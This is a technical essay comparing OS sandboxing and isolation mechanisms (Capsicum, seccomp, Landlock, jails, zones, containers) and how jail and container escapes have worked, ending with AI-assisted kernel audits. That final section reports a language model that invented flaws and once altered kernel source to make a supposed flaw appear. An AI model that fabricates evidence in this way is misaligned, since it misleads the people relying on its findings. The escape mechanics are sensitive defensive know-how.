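An ordinary file descriptor grants more than its holder may need. A process that opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore attaches to a descriptor a list of rights, chosen from about 60, that a process can shorten but never extend. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns descriptor numbers into open files. The designers changed that function to make every caller state the rights it needs, and the compiler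 reports any caller that does not. Other mistakes remain possible, and a later section covers a 2024 flaw in Capsicum.

### Four programs under Capsicum

Watson and colleagues tried Capsicum on `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic and has a long history of flaws in the code that interprets packets. The program opens its source of packets before it starts processing them in a loop, so a two-line change was enough to put the loop in capability mode. The loop could still read the user's keystrokes from the terminal, and it could no longer look up the names of computers, because the C library did not open its configuration file until the first lookup. They fixed the first problem with a few more lines of code and the second by sending lookups to a separate local service.

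A similar two-line change strengthened `dhclient`, which obtains a network address for the machine. It already used `chroot` and an unprivileged account, but its confined process could still query much of the system. Even in capability mode, it could send arbitrary messages to the system log and alter the record of its addresses, because it held open descriptors for both.

`gzip`, which compresses files, needed more work. Watson and colleagues divided it into one process that opens the files with the user's full rights and another that does the risky compression or decompression in a sandbox. The sandboxed process receives one descriptor for input and one for output. The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the program. The new version initially seemed faster only because the team had forgotten to pass the chosen compression level to the sandbox.

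The sandbox adds 2.4 milliseconds to each run of `gzip`, whatever the size of the file. That hardly matters for one large file, but a script that compresses 10,000 small ones would take 24 seconds longer. Capsicum's versions of system calls are a few percent slower than the ordinary ones.

Chromium already had different sandboxes on different systems, so Watson and colleagues could compare the amount of code each one needed.

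| System | Mechanism | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux | The original seccomp, with a wrapper for system calls | 11,301 |
| Linux | `chroot` with a setuid-root helper | 605 |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt, which applies a separate policy file | 560 |
| Linux | SELinux | 200 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

Capsicum's designers made this comparison themselves, and it somewhat favors their system. 100 lines were enough only because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes that exchange messages. The seccomp figure also predates the filters that Linux programs use today. Still, the SELinux version gave its sandboxes access to every file in `/etc`, so Capsicum's smaller size did not come from weaker protection.

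### Seccomp

The original seccomp of 2005 allowed a process only a few system calls. Since Linux 3.5, a process can instead supply a filter, a short program that the kernel runs each time the process makes a system call. The filter examines the call's number and arguments, and the kernel allows the call, returns an error or ends the process. For example, a filter can allow `write` only when the first argument is 1, the descriptor for standard output. Child processes inherit the filter.

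A filter cannot check which file a process is trying to open. The process passes the kernel a pointer, the memory address of the file's path, and a filter cannot read what is stored there. Even if it could, another thread could change the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel opened the file. A filter can therefore forbid opening any file, or opening files for writing, but cannot allow one file and refuse another.

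Programmers also have to know which system calls their libraries make. A program that uses the C library to get a file's size may call `fstat`, `fstat64` or `newfstatat`, depending on the library and the processor.

### pledge and unveil

OpenBSD sorts system calls into named groups, called promises, so that programmers do not have to list them individually. A picture viewer could restrict itself with two lines:

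```
unveil("/home/ann/pictures", "r");
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The first line limits the viewer's file access to reading from one directory. The second allows basic input and output (`stdio`, which covers 69 system calls) and reading files by path (`rpath`). If the viewer tries to open a network connection, the kernel terminates the viewer. A program can make a broad pledge at startup and a narrower one later.

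The groups are less precise than a good seccomp filter. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, compared versions of `arping`, a relative of `ping`. The OpenBSD version makes two promises and leaves the whole file system visible, while the Linux version's filter allows nine system calls and restricts the arguments of several. But `xwallpaper`, which sets the desktop background, uses seccomp on Linux only to imitate `pledge`, by listing the same 69 calls.

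A pledge does not carry over to a new program that the process starts with `exec`. This helped the developer of `gmid`, a small server that runs separate scripts to produce some of its pages. Under seccomp and Capsicum, the scripts would inherit the server's restrictions and might fail, so he split the server in two and left the part that starts scripts unconfined. Under `pledge`, he could restrict both parts. But an attacker who controls a process allowed to start programs can get around its pledge by starting another program.

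### Landlock

Landlock, added in Linux 5.13, can distinguish between files, which seccomp cannot. A process lists the kinds of action to restrict, and the kernel blocks them except where a rule allows them. A rule might allow reading anywhere under `/usr`. The process can later add more layers of rules, up to 16 in total, but can never remove one. The kernel allows an action only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions allow it. Child processes inherit all the layers.

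Landlock's developers have extended it in numbered versions.

| Landlock version | What a program can newly restrict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2–3 | Moving files between directories, and shortening them |
| 4 | TCP connections and servers, by port |
| 5 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and connections to other local programs through sockets without a path |
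| 9 | Connections to other local programs through sockets with a path |
| 10 | UDP traffic, by port |
| 12 | Linux capabilities and the use of namespaces |

Salaün proposed the newest rules in March 2026 to limit the risks of user namespaces. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, was still submitting them for review in late July. They appear in the October 2026 edition of the kernel's Landlock documentation but not the June edition, so few installed kernels can have them yet.

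The documentation also lists several gaps. Landlock cannot stop a program from looking up a file's size and dates, or from changing a file's owner or permissions where the ordinary rules allow it. Files that the program opened before restricting itself stay open. The network rules apply to port numbers, not addresses, so a program allowed to use port 443 can contact any web server on that port. They also do not cover less common protocols such as SCTP.

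Older kernels lack some of these restrictions. The documentation advises programs to check the version and apply whatever the kernel supports, so that they keep running. This is sensible for most software, but the same program may then have much weaker protection on one machine than on another.

### Why Linux requires no_new_privs

An ordinary process has to set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can install a seccomp filter or enforce Landlock rules. From then on, `exec` ignores the setuid bit and any capabilities attached to a program file. The process can still start a setuid-root program, but the program runs with the user's own rights. Children inherit the flag, and no process can clear it.

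Without this requirement, an attacker could use a sandbox to exploit a privileged program. A seccomp filter can make a system call appear to succeed without doing anything. If an attacker did this to `setuid` and then started a setuid-root program that tried to drop its privileges, the program would keep running as root, as `sendmail` did in 2000.

The flag also keeps a confined process from regaining privilege. Without it, a setuid-root program started from a Landlock sandbox would run with root's power. The sandbox's rules would still apply, but they cannot prevent changes of file ownership, so an attacker who took over the program could take ownership of other users' files. Capsicum also prevents this, because a process in capability mode cannot gain privilege from a setuid program.

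`no_new_privs` does not stop a process from creating a user namespace and receiving every capability inside it. A seccomp filter or Landlock's newest rules can block this.

### A file converter

Suppose a program converts `photo.png` into `photo.jpg`. It needs to read one file and write another, but it does not need the network. The code that interprets the picture is complicated and may contain a buffer overflow, so the program should restrict itself before it reads the first byte.

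Under Capsicum, the main steps are:

```
in  = open("photo.png", O_RDONLY);
out = open("photo.jpg", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_TRUNC, 0600);
cap_rights_limit(in,  &read_and_seek);
cap_rights_limit(out, &write_and_seek);
cap_enter();
convert(in, out);
```

The program opens both files while it still has the user's rights, restricts what each descriptor can do, and then enters capability mode. It should also limit its terminal descriptors, as `tcpdump` did. A real program must check every call for errors. Otherwise, if `cap_enter` failed, it would convert the picture without any protection.

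On Linux, the program opens the files in the same way and continues with:

```
prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(no_access, 0);
seccomp_load(filter);
convert(in, out);
```

Here `no_access` is a set of Landlock rules that controls every file and network action and allows none. The two open files still work because Landlock does not apply to them. The filter allows reading, writing, moving within a file, allocating memory and exiting. The filter has to come last because it would block the call that sets up Landlock.

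Now a malicious picture gives an attacker control of the converter.

| The attacker tries to | Capsicum | Landlock alone | Seccomp filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's private key | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Change the permissions of the user's other files | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Send the picture to a server over TCP | Refused | Refused from version 4 | Refused |
| Stop the user's other programs | Refused | Refused from version 6 | Refused |
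| Write harmful data to `photo.jpg` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the mechanisms can prevent the last attack, because the converter's job is to write that file. The attacker can use the file to exploit any flaw in the way another program reads pictures.

For a converter this simple, the filter provides nearly all the protection and Landlock is a backup. Landlock becomes necessary if the program has to open a file partway through, such as a colour profile named in the picture. The filter must then allow the program to open files for reading, which would expose the private key, but a Landlock rule can limit reading to the directory of profiles. Under Capsicum, the program would open that directory in advance and look up profiles relative to its descriptor. If a library opens the profile by its full path, someone has to change the library.

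### Few programs restrict themselves

Alhindi and Hallett searched the packaged software of four systems in 2023 for direct use of these mechanisms. They also checked which processes on a newly installed system were using any of these mechanisms just after the system had started.

| System | Packages that restrict themselves | Restricted processes after startup |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
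| Fedora 37 | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

The package figures are rough because some packages contain only documentation, and 97 of Debian's 406 are versions of Firefox. Two years after Landlock's release, no package in either Linux distribution used it to build a sandbox.

`gmid` needed 549 lines of code for seccomp, 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`, and 28 for Capsicum. Capsicum needed the least code here but was the least used, so a simple interface does not guarantee that people will use it. OpenBSD and FreeBSD each maintain many of the programs that start with the system and could have restricted their own. OpenBSD did so for nearly all of them, but for a much smaller share of its ordinary packages, which come mostly from outside developers.

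Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers who had used seccomp before an hour to restrict a 115-line program that checked whether a server was reachable and kept a log. Six produced a working sandbox, and no two were alike. The sandboxes allowed 9 to 27 system calls and added 19 to 298 lines of code.

Most participants ran the program under `strace` to see which calls it made. Two allowed every call in the list, including those the program made only while starting. Their filters let an attacker start new programs, which defeats much of a filter's purpose. A list made this way can also be too short, because it covers only what happened during that run. One participant, who took longer than anyone else who finished, had ChatGPT write a filter from the list. The program later crashed the first time it renamed its full log file.

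Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to support general conclusions, and the deadline may have made the work less careful. But these developers were experienced, and the program was unusually short. Larger programs are likely to be harder to restrict because they contain more code that rarely runs, where a forgotten system call can cause a crash.

Much of the difficulty comes from how programs are structured rather than from the interface. The safest design opens every file and connection before handling untrusted data, but many programs don't work in that order. None of the seven participants rearranged the program to allow a stricter filter, and one said he did not want to "modify my entire program" for seccomp. The same problem caused the failed name lookups in `tcpdump` and forced the developer of `gmid` to split his server.

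A small launcher can restrict a program without changing it. Seccomp filters and Landlock rules survive `exec`, so the launcher can apply them to itself and then start the program. Some coding agents run commands this way, as a later section explains. Capsicum is less suitable because an unmodified program expects to open files by path. A launcher has to allow everything the program needs during its whole run, so it cannot confine the converter as tightly as the converter can confine itself.

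## The same compromised server under each mechanism

Most programs never restrict themselves, so their confinement depends on what an administrator sets up around them. Suppose a shop's web server has a buffer overflow, and an attacker uses it to run his instructions inside the server process. The server started as root because it needed port 80. It uses the shop's web pages and customer orders. The same machine holds payroll records and runs a payroll database, both unrelated to the shop.

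The table compares five ways to confine this server. The chroot is on a current Linux system, the jail and the zone work as they did when FreeBSD 4.0 and Solaris 10 came out, and the container uses Docker's current defaults. In these four, the attacker controls a process with user ID 0. This is the worst case, because many servers run only one process as root and handle visitors under an ordinary account. In the fifth, a Linux server runs under an ordinary account, `www`, with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE as its only capability.

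The attacker has no kernel flaw to exploit. The zone has a network address, although the simplest zone Price and Tucker created had no network.

| Can the attacker... | chroot alone | Jail, FreeBSD 4.0 | Default zone, Solaris 10 | Linux process with one capability | Default Docker container |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server's own data? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files outside? | Yes, by escaping | No | No | Yes, where permission bits allow | No |
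| Signal an outside process? | Yes | No | No | Only those of `www` | No |
| Bind port 80? | Yes | On the jail's address | On the zone's address | Yes | On the container's address |
| Send forged packets? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, on the container's network |
| Mount a file system? | Yes | No | Some types | Not on the host | No |
| Create a device node? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but not use it to open a disk |
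| Load a kernel module? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Use up memory? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send data to a remote host? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### chroot and the Linux process

An attacker with root in a chroot could reach the payroll records even if the well-known `..` escape were blocked. The attacker could create a device node for the disk and read it directly, mount the disk inside the chroot's directory tree, or load a module that changes how the kernel checks files. A jail has to refuse all of these requests to keep its files separate from the host's.

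The whole file tree is still visible to the Linux process, because its one capability does not affect file access. As `www`, the attacker can read any world-readable file, including the list of accounts in `/etc/passwd` and, if someone has set their permissions carelessly, the payroll records. He can normally list every process on the machine but can stop only those that run as `www`, which may include a second website under the same account.

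CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets a process use any port below 1024, not just port 80, according to the edition of the Linux manual at man.cx. If the machine has no mail server, the attacker could therefore start a fake one on port 25.

The refusals in the Linux column hold only if the attacker gains no new privileges. He can start any setuid-root program that `www` may run, and a flaw in one could give him full root. The server can prevent this by setting `no_new_privs` on itself before it handles any visitors. A container has a similar limit built in. Red Hat notes that its processes cannot regain a capability the runtime dropped, even through a setuid program.

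Many Linux distributions also let `www` create a user namespace. The attacker would hold every capability inside it and could create mount and network namespaces in which to mount a temporary file system or open a raw socket. This would not expose the payroll records by itself, because processes outside the mount namespace would not see the mount and the network namespace would have no outside connection.

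### The zone's mounts

A zone allows some mounts that a jail blocked, because every zone requires the `sys_mount` privilege. Several of the file systems that Oracle lists as mountable by root inside a zone need a disk device, which a default zone does not have. The attacker can still mount temporary in-memory storage, a second view of a directory he already sees, or files from a remote NFS server.

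The attacker could therefore run his own NFS server elsewhere and mount its files in the zone. Device nodes on the mount would not work, but he could use it to bring in tools and copy out orders. The administrator could not read the mounted files from the global zone, because NFS mounts made in a zone are accessible only from that zone.

### Forged packets and device nodes in a container

Docker keeps CAP_NET_RAW by default, so an attacker in a default container in 2026 can forge packets, which the jail of 2000 did not allow. The attacker could use them to impersonate another container on the same virtual network. A Docker checklist published by the security company Tenable recommends removing the capability for this reason unless the container needs it.

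Most web servers would lose nothing if Docker dropped CAP_NET_RAW. The usual objection is that some network tools would stop working, as Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* mentions, but this no longer applies to `ping`. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 3* removes the capability from `ping` on a test machine and finds that `ping` still works. Linux has a setting that lets chosen groups of users send `ping`'s requests without privilege, and Docker has turned it on in containers since 2020.

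The device-node row overstates the risk for containers. Docker also keeps CAP_MKNOD, so root in the container can create a node with the disk's device numbers, but can't open it. The kernel checks the attempt against a separate list of permitted devices, which the runtime attached to the container's control group, and the disk is not on that list. Changing the list requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which Docker drops.

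### Memory

The attacker can use up memory in all five settings because none of them limits a whole environment's memory by default. Per-process limits may slow him down. He can raise them as root in a chroot, but not as `www` or as root in a default container, because there he lacks CAP_SYS_RESOURCE.

In the first Solaris 10 release, an administrator could set only a weak memory cap. Gregg capped a web server in a zone at 32 megabytes and then sent it many requests. Its processes grew to 56 megabytes before the capping service forced them down to 29. Gregg ran that service and stored its settings inside the zone, so an intruder with root there could have switched it off.

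According to Oracle, the August 2007 update let the global administrator set optional caps from outside the zone. A default zone can also lock memory, which stops the kernel from moving it to disk, and Oracle suggests a separate limit so that one zone cannot lock all the memory. Current FreeBSD and Docker also offer limits, but the administrator has to set them.

### Boundaries around root and limits within them

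Capabilities alone do not partition the system. The Linux process cannot load a module because it lacks the required capability, but only the permission bits on the payroll records stop it from reading them. If those bits are set wrongly, the process can read the records. Root in a jail or zone cannot read them even then, because the files are outside its directory tree.

Inside the boundary, the order is reversed. Root in a jail can replace the web server's program, erase its logs, add accounts and install a program that starts at the next boot. An attacker running as `www` cannot do this if root owns those files. A default Solaris 10 zone falls between the two, since its `/usr` is read-only but its `/etc` is not. Root in a container can also rewrite the container's files, but replacing the container with a fresh copy discards those changes.

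None of the defaults protects the customer orders. The server has to read them and communicate over the network, so the attacker can do both. An administrator can restrict the connections. Kamp and Watson pointed out that firewall rules for a jail's address can limit which services the jail uses, and a simple web server may never need to open a connection to another machine. But the attacker can still visit the site and have the server put the stolen orders in its reply.

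Protecting the orders requires changing how the shop's software works. For example, the web server could pass each new order to a separate program and have no way to read old ones. An attacker who took over the server would then see only the orders that arrived while he controlled it.

### Decisions left to the administrator

The administrator of a jail makes few decisions about privilege but has to set up a small system. Kamp and Watson's list of setup tasks includes emptying the table of disks to mount, configuring name lookups, and setting the root password and time zone. Most are familiar from setting up any new machine. The administrator also has to stop the host's services from answering on the jail's address and later update the jail's copy of FreeBSD.

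Sun reduced this work for zones. Price and Tucker wanted administrators to be "pilots, not mechanics". A zone's only compulsory setting is its directory. Gregg installed a zone in about ten minutes. He recommended applying operating-system patches from the global zone, which then updated every other zone. For every patch in a set, the patch tool started and stopped each zone that was not already running, which added considerable time.

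To set up the Linux process, the administrator has to know what the server needs. A server that only binds port 80 needs one capability, but its account must also be able to read its encryption keys and write its logs. When the software's needs are less obvious, the administrator has to search through manuals and error messages, as Kerrisk described.

By contrast, Docker starts a container with settings that suit most software. This saves work at first, but the administrator has to decide what to remove, and the container still works if nothing is removed. Datadog recommends dropping all capabilities and then adding back only those the program uses. Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* warns that a stricter system-call filter may also stop some applications from working.

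### Changes to programs

Jails and zones both run ordinary server software without changes. Kamp and Watson named the Apache web server among the programs that behaved normally in a jail. The programs that fail are mostly tools for managing hardware. Oracle lists programs that fail in a zone because they need devices the zone lacks, including those that write CDs or report the machine's hardware configuration.

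Docker containers also run unmodified programs, though someone has to package each program with its libraries. A chroot directory must contain the same files.

Running the server with Linux capabilities requires the most adaptation. A server that checks for user ID 0, or expects to start as root and switch accounts later, may refuse to run as `www`. Changing a configuration file is enough for some servers, while others need new code.

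### New kernel code

Jails have the safest default of the five, because FreeBSD 4.0 denied root in a jail any new privileged operation unless a developer made an exception. The worst default is chroot's, because root in a chroot can automatically perform every new privileged operation.

A Solaris developer could keep a new operation out of zones by giving it its own privilege. But zones hold `sys_admin` by default, so root in every zone could use an operation placed under that privilege. A new part of the kernel that isn't divided between zones may also affect all of them.

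According to the Linux manual, kernel developers should put a new feature under an existing capability where possible, preferably one that programs already need for related work. A process with only CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE is therefore unlikely to gain much power from a kernel update, unless the update adds a feature that requires no capability.

By default, Docker also filters a container's system calls and allows only those on a list, so a container cannot use a new call until Docker's developers add it. The filter gives less protection when someone adds a feature to a call already on the list.

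### Watching the server from outside

Zones are the easiest to observe. The global administrator can list the memory and processor use of each zone, so a zone that is using up the machine's resources is easy to spot. In Price and Tucker's sample listing, one zone was using 45% of the memory. The audit system labels each event with the zone where it happened, and the global administrator can read the records of every zone. Price and Tucker thought this would help administrators detect intrusions.

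An administrator can also use trustworthy tools in the global zone to examine a suspect zone while it is running. However, Oracle says that only backup programs should access a zone's files directly from outside, and that a zone on a public network may no longer be secure. It forbids running `pkgchk`, which checks installed software for altered files, on a zone's directory from the global zone, which rules out an obvious way to look for programs that an intruder has replaced.

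In FreeBSD 4.0, the host's process list marked jailed processes with a J but did not show which jail each belonged to. To identify the jail, the administrator had to rely on its host name, which could be changed.

Root on a Linux host can also see a container's processes, but must use control groups or the runtime's records to identify which container they belong to. The process running as `www` appears in the ordinary process list, where the administrator can easily watch it, but the attacker can also watch the administrator's processes there.

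### Choosing between them

Jails are well suited to the task Kamp wrote them for, which is giving root access to customers who do not trust each other. Current FreeBSD is a better choice than version 4.0 because the administrator can also limit each customer's share of the machine's resources.

Zones are better for a company that wants to run several large applications on one server and track the resources each one uses. Their resource controls, per-zone records and central patching matter more here than the number of privileged operations they block. The company does have to run Solaris or one of its descendants.

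A Linux capability is the better tool when one trusted program needs a single root privilege and should otherwise have an ordinary user's rights. It suits a network server whose files are already well protected. It is a poor way to separate the shop from the payroll system, because a compromised shop could still try to reach every file and process on the machine.

Containers suit companies that run many copies of an application and replace them often, but they depend more on good configuration than the other mechanisms do. chroot remains useful for building software against a separate set of files, but it should not be used to confine a process that keeps root.

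The best choice for the shop's web server is to combine a partition with a small set of privileges. The administrator could run the server under an ordinary account in a container, with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE attached to its program file and all other capabilities dropped. The attacker could no longer forge packets, create device nodes or rewrite files that the container's root owns. A memory limit would stop him from using up the machine's memory, but he could still read the orders and send them elsewhere.

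## How isolation on a shared kernel fails

A jail, zone or container protects data such as payroll records only if the shared kernel enforces the partition's limits correctly. A kernel bug may expose the host and every other partition. Attackers have also escaped without a kernel bug, by tricking a tool that operates inside the partition with root privileges or by using a control that someone left accessible to them.

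### Kernel code that trusts root

Much of FreeBSD's kernel is older than jails, and its programmers assumed that anyone with user ID 0 already controlled the machine. Ilja van Sprundel of the security company IOActive and Michael Smith, an independent programmer, investigated how an attacker with root in a jail could escape. They presented their findings in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg.

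In *Escaping Containment*, van Sprundel and Smith audited the kernel code that a jailed process can still reach, including the privileged operations open to a jail's root. They looked for memory errors, faulty logic and race conditions (errors that appear only when two actions happen at nearly the same time). They found roughly 50 issues in several parts of the kernel. Some were buffer overflows or leaks of kernel memory. Others let a process demand unlimited memory or made the kernel miscount the references to an object.

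Many of these issues could crash the machine or help an attacker gain power outside the jail, but not every one is a way to escape. Van Sprundel and Smith built working attacks for only a few. A FreeBSD user who summarised the talk in *Security audit of jails (39c3) done by Ilja van Sprundel* counted more than five working attacks, while another, in *From the 39c3*, saw five in the speakers' published code. The first user also quoted van Sprundel as saying that exploitation was "realistic and way too easy".

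Kamp and Watson's review of the root checks determined which code a jailed root may call, but it could not remove bugs from that code. An overflow in a function that only the host's root can call is a minor bug, because that user can load code into the kernel anyway. If a later feature lets a jail's root call the function, the same overflow may allow an escape. Unprivileged user namespaces similarly exposed Linux kernel code that only the host's root could call before.

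One of FreeBSD's packet filters, ipfilter, had a simpler version of the problem. Until 2022, a jail that used the host's network had full access to the filter's rules, address translation and logs for the whole machine. The FreeBSD Project fixed this by letting a jail make changes only if it has its own network stack (VNET). But root in a VNET jail can still call ipfilter's code, and one of the five published attacks uses ipfilter.

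Van Sprundel and Smith disclosed their findings to FreeBSD's security team and are working with it on repairs. Van Sprundel praised the team as professional and helpful. It is hard to tell how far the repairs have got. One forum user worried that the findings did not seem to be appearing as security advisories, and another replied that more code changes were coming. FreeBSD has closed several routes out of jails since the talk, but it did not credit the audit in its jail advisories of January, February and June 2026. In November, OpenNET's *Уязвимости во FreeBSD, приводящие к повышению привилегий* (2026) listed 25 more repaired flaws. One was an overflow in netlink, an interface for network settings, that could let a process bypass a jail's isolation.

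The speakers called for more auditing and recommended that FreeBSD's status tools stop revealing kernel memory addresses, which help attackers target their exploits. They also suggested checking arithmetic for overflow and using Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. One listener thought they had said that Rust would have prevented most of the flaws. But rewriting a kernel takes years, and developers can still give a jail's root user the wrong permissions in any language.

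### Errors in code that any process can call

An attacker does not always need root to exploit a kernel flaw. LINUX.ORG.RU's *Уязвимости в Linux и FreeBSD, позволяющие получить root-доступ в системе* (2026) describes CVE-2026-53361, a flaw in Linux's Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The kernel kept using memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills such memory with their own data can sometimes take control of the kernel.

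A public exploit escapes from containers on Ubuntu 24.04, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and Debian 13. The attacker must be able to run code in a container on an unpatched kernel. Linux 7.1 fixes the flaw, as do updates 6.18.38, 6.12.95 and 6.6.144 to older versions. Blocking the faulty code until the kernel is updated is rarely practical, because so many programs depend on these sockets.

New code can have similar flaws, as the jail descriptors in FreeBSD 15.0 did. If a program supplied an invalid descriptor, the kernel reduced the reference count of the caller's own jail twice, the second time while handling the error. The kernel could therefore free the jail's data structure while processes were still using it. According to the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:38.jail* (2026), any local user could trigger this. On the host it usually crashed the machine, but a user inside a jail might have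 been able to gain privilege. FreeBSD released patches on 30 June 2026 and had no workaround.

Capsicum restricts a process much more than a jail does, but the process still has to call some kernel code. In 2024 the FreeBSD Foundation commissioned the security company Synacktiv to audit the code that a process can reach from capability mode. *Security Audit of the Capsicum and bhyve Subsystems* (Pronchery, Sowerby and colleagues, 2024) reports that Synacktiv spent 40 person-days on the Capsicum part, found five issues in it, and considered Capsicum generally well written and mature.

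The only critical vulnerability, CVE-2024-43102, was in the code for locks that threads use to take turns. If several threads released a lock at once, the kernel could miscount the lock's users and keep using freed memory. An attacker who already controlled a sandboxed program might have escaped this way, no matter how few rights the program's descriptors carried. FreeBSD published a fix on 4 September 2024.

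Another flaw, rated high, was in the library that carries messages between a sandboxed program and its helper services, such as the one that looks up names for `tcpdump`. FreeBSD had to update its fix two weeks later.

Five issues is far fewer than the jail audit's 50, which is consistent with capability mode exposing less of the kernel. But the two teams worked separately and may have spent very different amounts of time, so the counts are only weak evidence that Capsicum is safer.

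### References that cross the boundary

A jail limits which files a process can find by path, but an open file descriptor keeps working after one process passes it to another. CVE-2025-15576 arose because the kernel's check on paths did not account for descriptors from another jail.

An administrator can make one directory appear in several jails with a `nullfs` mount. Programs in two of these jails can then connect through a socket in the shared directory and pass open directories to each other. As the kernel follows a path, it checks at each step whether it has reached the root directory of the process's jail. If the process starts from a directory outside its jail, the kernel never reaches that root, so it never stops the lookup, much as in the old `chroot` escape. According to the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:04.jail* (2026), the process could then reach the full file system.

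The attacker needed control of processes in both jails and a shared directory set up by the administrator, so a hosting company that kept its customers' files entirely separate was not exposed. FreeBSD patched versions 14.3 and 13.5 in February 2026. Even on a patched system, the administrator must prevent ordinary users on the host from passing open directories to a jailed process.

A related flaw, CVE-2025-15547, affected jails whose root user was allowed to create `nullfs` mounts, a permission that is off by default. FreeBSD VuXML's *Jail escape by a privileged user via nullfs* (2026) explains that where an administrator had turned it on, another weakness in path lookup let the jail's root reach all the files of the host or the parent jail.

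FreeBSD patched its releases almost seven months after it first corrected each flaw in its source code. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:02.jail* (2026) dates the first correction of the mount flaw to 30 June 2025, in the development branch for version 14, and the patch for the 14.3 release to 27 January 2026. For the descriptor flaw, the dates are 29 July 2025 and 24 February 2026. In the meantime, an attacker could have compared the corrected source code with the release people were running.

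### Tools that work inside the partition

The tool that builds or enters a partition usually has more power than any program inside it. Sun therefore prevented `zlogin` from opening files in a zone. Container runtimes cannot easily follow that rule. `runc`, which Docker and many other systems use to start containers, has to assemble the container's file tree from files that a stranger may have prepared.

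In January 2024, `runc`'s developers announced the vulnerability CVE-2024-21626. `runc` had accidentally left open a descriptor for a directory on the host, and a process could start in the container with that directory as its working directory, which placed it outside the container's file tree. The attack required the victim to run a malicious image (the package of files from which a container starts) or to start another program in a container that the attacker already controlled. Version 1.1.12 closes the descriptor and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

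The `runc` developers announced three more flaws in November 2025: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. While starting a container, `runc` covers some sensitive files under `/proc` and writes security settings to others. An attacker with some influence over the container's image or mounts could substitute a different file during these steps, causing `runc` to leave a sensitive file exposed or write to the wrong one. Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 check more carefully which file they have opened.

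User namespaces would have stopped most of the November attacks if the host's root had no ID inside the container, because the files the attackers wanted to change belong to the host's root.

### Settings that leave a way out

An administrator can also undo the isolation with a setting. Docker's background service takes commands through a control socket, which some monitoring and build tools use from inside a container. A container with access to the socket has the equivalent of root on the host. Docker is designed to work this way, so a patch can't fix the problem, and the administrator has to remove the container's access.

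Docker made a similar mistake in Docker Desktop, its version for personal computers. By default, any Linux container could reach the service over an internal network, even if nobody had shared the socket with it, so an attacker only needed to run code in a container on an affected computer. Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-9074, in version 4.44.3 in August 2025 and warned that its optional Enhanced Container Isolation did not prevent the attack.

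An exposed device node for the host's disk is just as dangerous, so Sun blocked device nodes on zones' mounts after its contest.

Settings also determine which kernel flaws an attacker can use. CVE-2026-72018, which Linux developers fixed in July 2026, lets a process with CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host become root there. A default Docker container lacks that capability. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, many privileged containers need it, so a malicious program in one of them could in theory take over the host.

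### AI models that find kernel flaws

The security company XBOW found that last flaw with an AI system, which did most of the work, from reading the code to developing an attack. The code originally served IBM mainframes, and few people had examined it before recent changes to Linux made it reachable on ordinary computers. AI models can search neglected code like this, or the old FreeBSD code that trusts root, with much less human labour than before.

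In *FreeBSoD*, Adam Crosser of the security company Praetorian recounts how he followed up the jail audit. After watching the talk, he used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, in February 2026 to examine parts of the kernel that jailed processes can reach. His subscription cost about $100 a month. A few days of work uncovered real flaws, and another weekend produced two working escapes from a jail.

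The model also made many mistakes. It often reported flaws that did not exist, and once it changed the kernel's source code to make a supposed flaw appear. Crosser therefore had it test its claims on a kernel that detects memory errors. He got better results by asking about one kind of flaw in one part of the kernel than by asking for any security problem. His account suggests that a skilled person with a good test can find flaws much faster with a model, but it does not show that the model could do this unsupervised.

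Other teams reported similar results. In May 2026 another security company, Calif, said in *An AI audit of FreeBSD* that it had reported 15 kernel flaws. Five let a local user gain privileges, three let a remote attacker run code, and one let a program escape from a virtual machine. AI wrote the three attacks published with the post, and Calif's staff checked that they worked. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, reported a Linux flaw, found with the help of AI, that gives an attacker root access.

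XBOW, Praetorian and Calif all promote their own AI-assisted security work, so they have a reason to emphasise success. But FreeBSD's own records support the general claim. The June advisory on jail descriptors credits researchers at Tsinghua University who used GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the *FreeBSD Status Report Second Quarter 2026* (2026), Pierre Pronchery writes that the "new wave of LLM-assisted disclosures" has been "hard to miss". Pronchery, lead author on the 2024 audit report, joined the project's security team to help with incoming reports and find ways to handle more of them.

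Repairs now seem to be the bottleneck. Crosser reported about eight flaws to the FreeBSD team. One let any local user crash the machine, and the team released a patch for it the day after his report, but the others were still awaiting repair several months later. He thinks the team's volunteers are probably overwhelmed. Calif arranged a direct channel to the team and agreed to send only serious flaws, and the team then repaired many of them within days.

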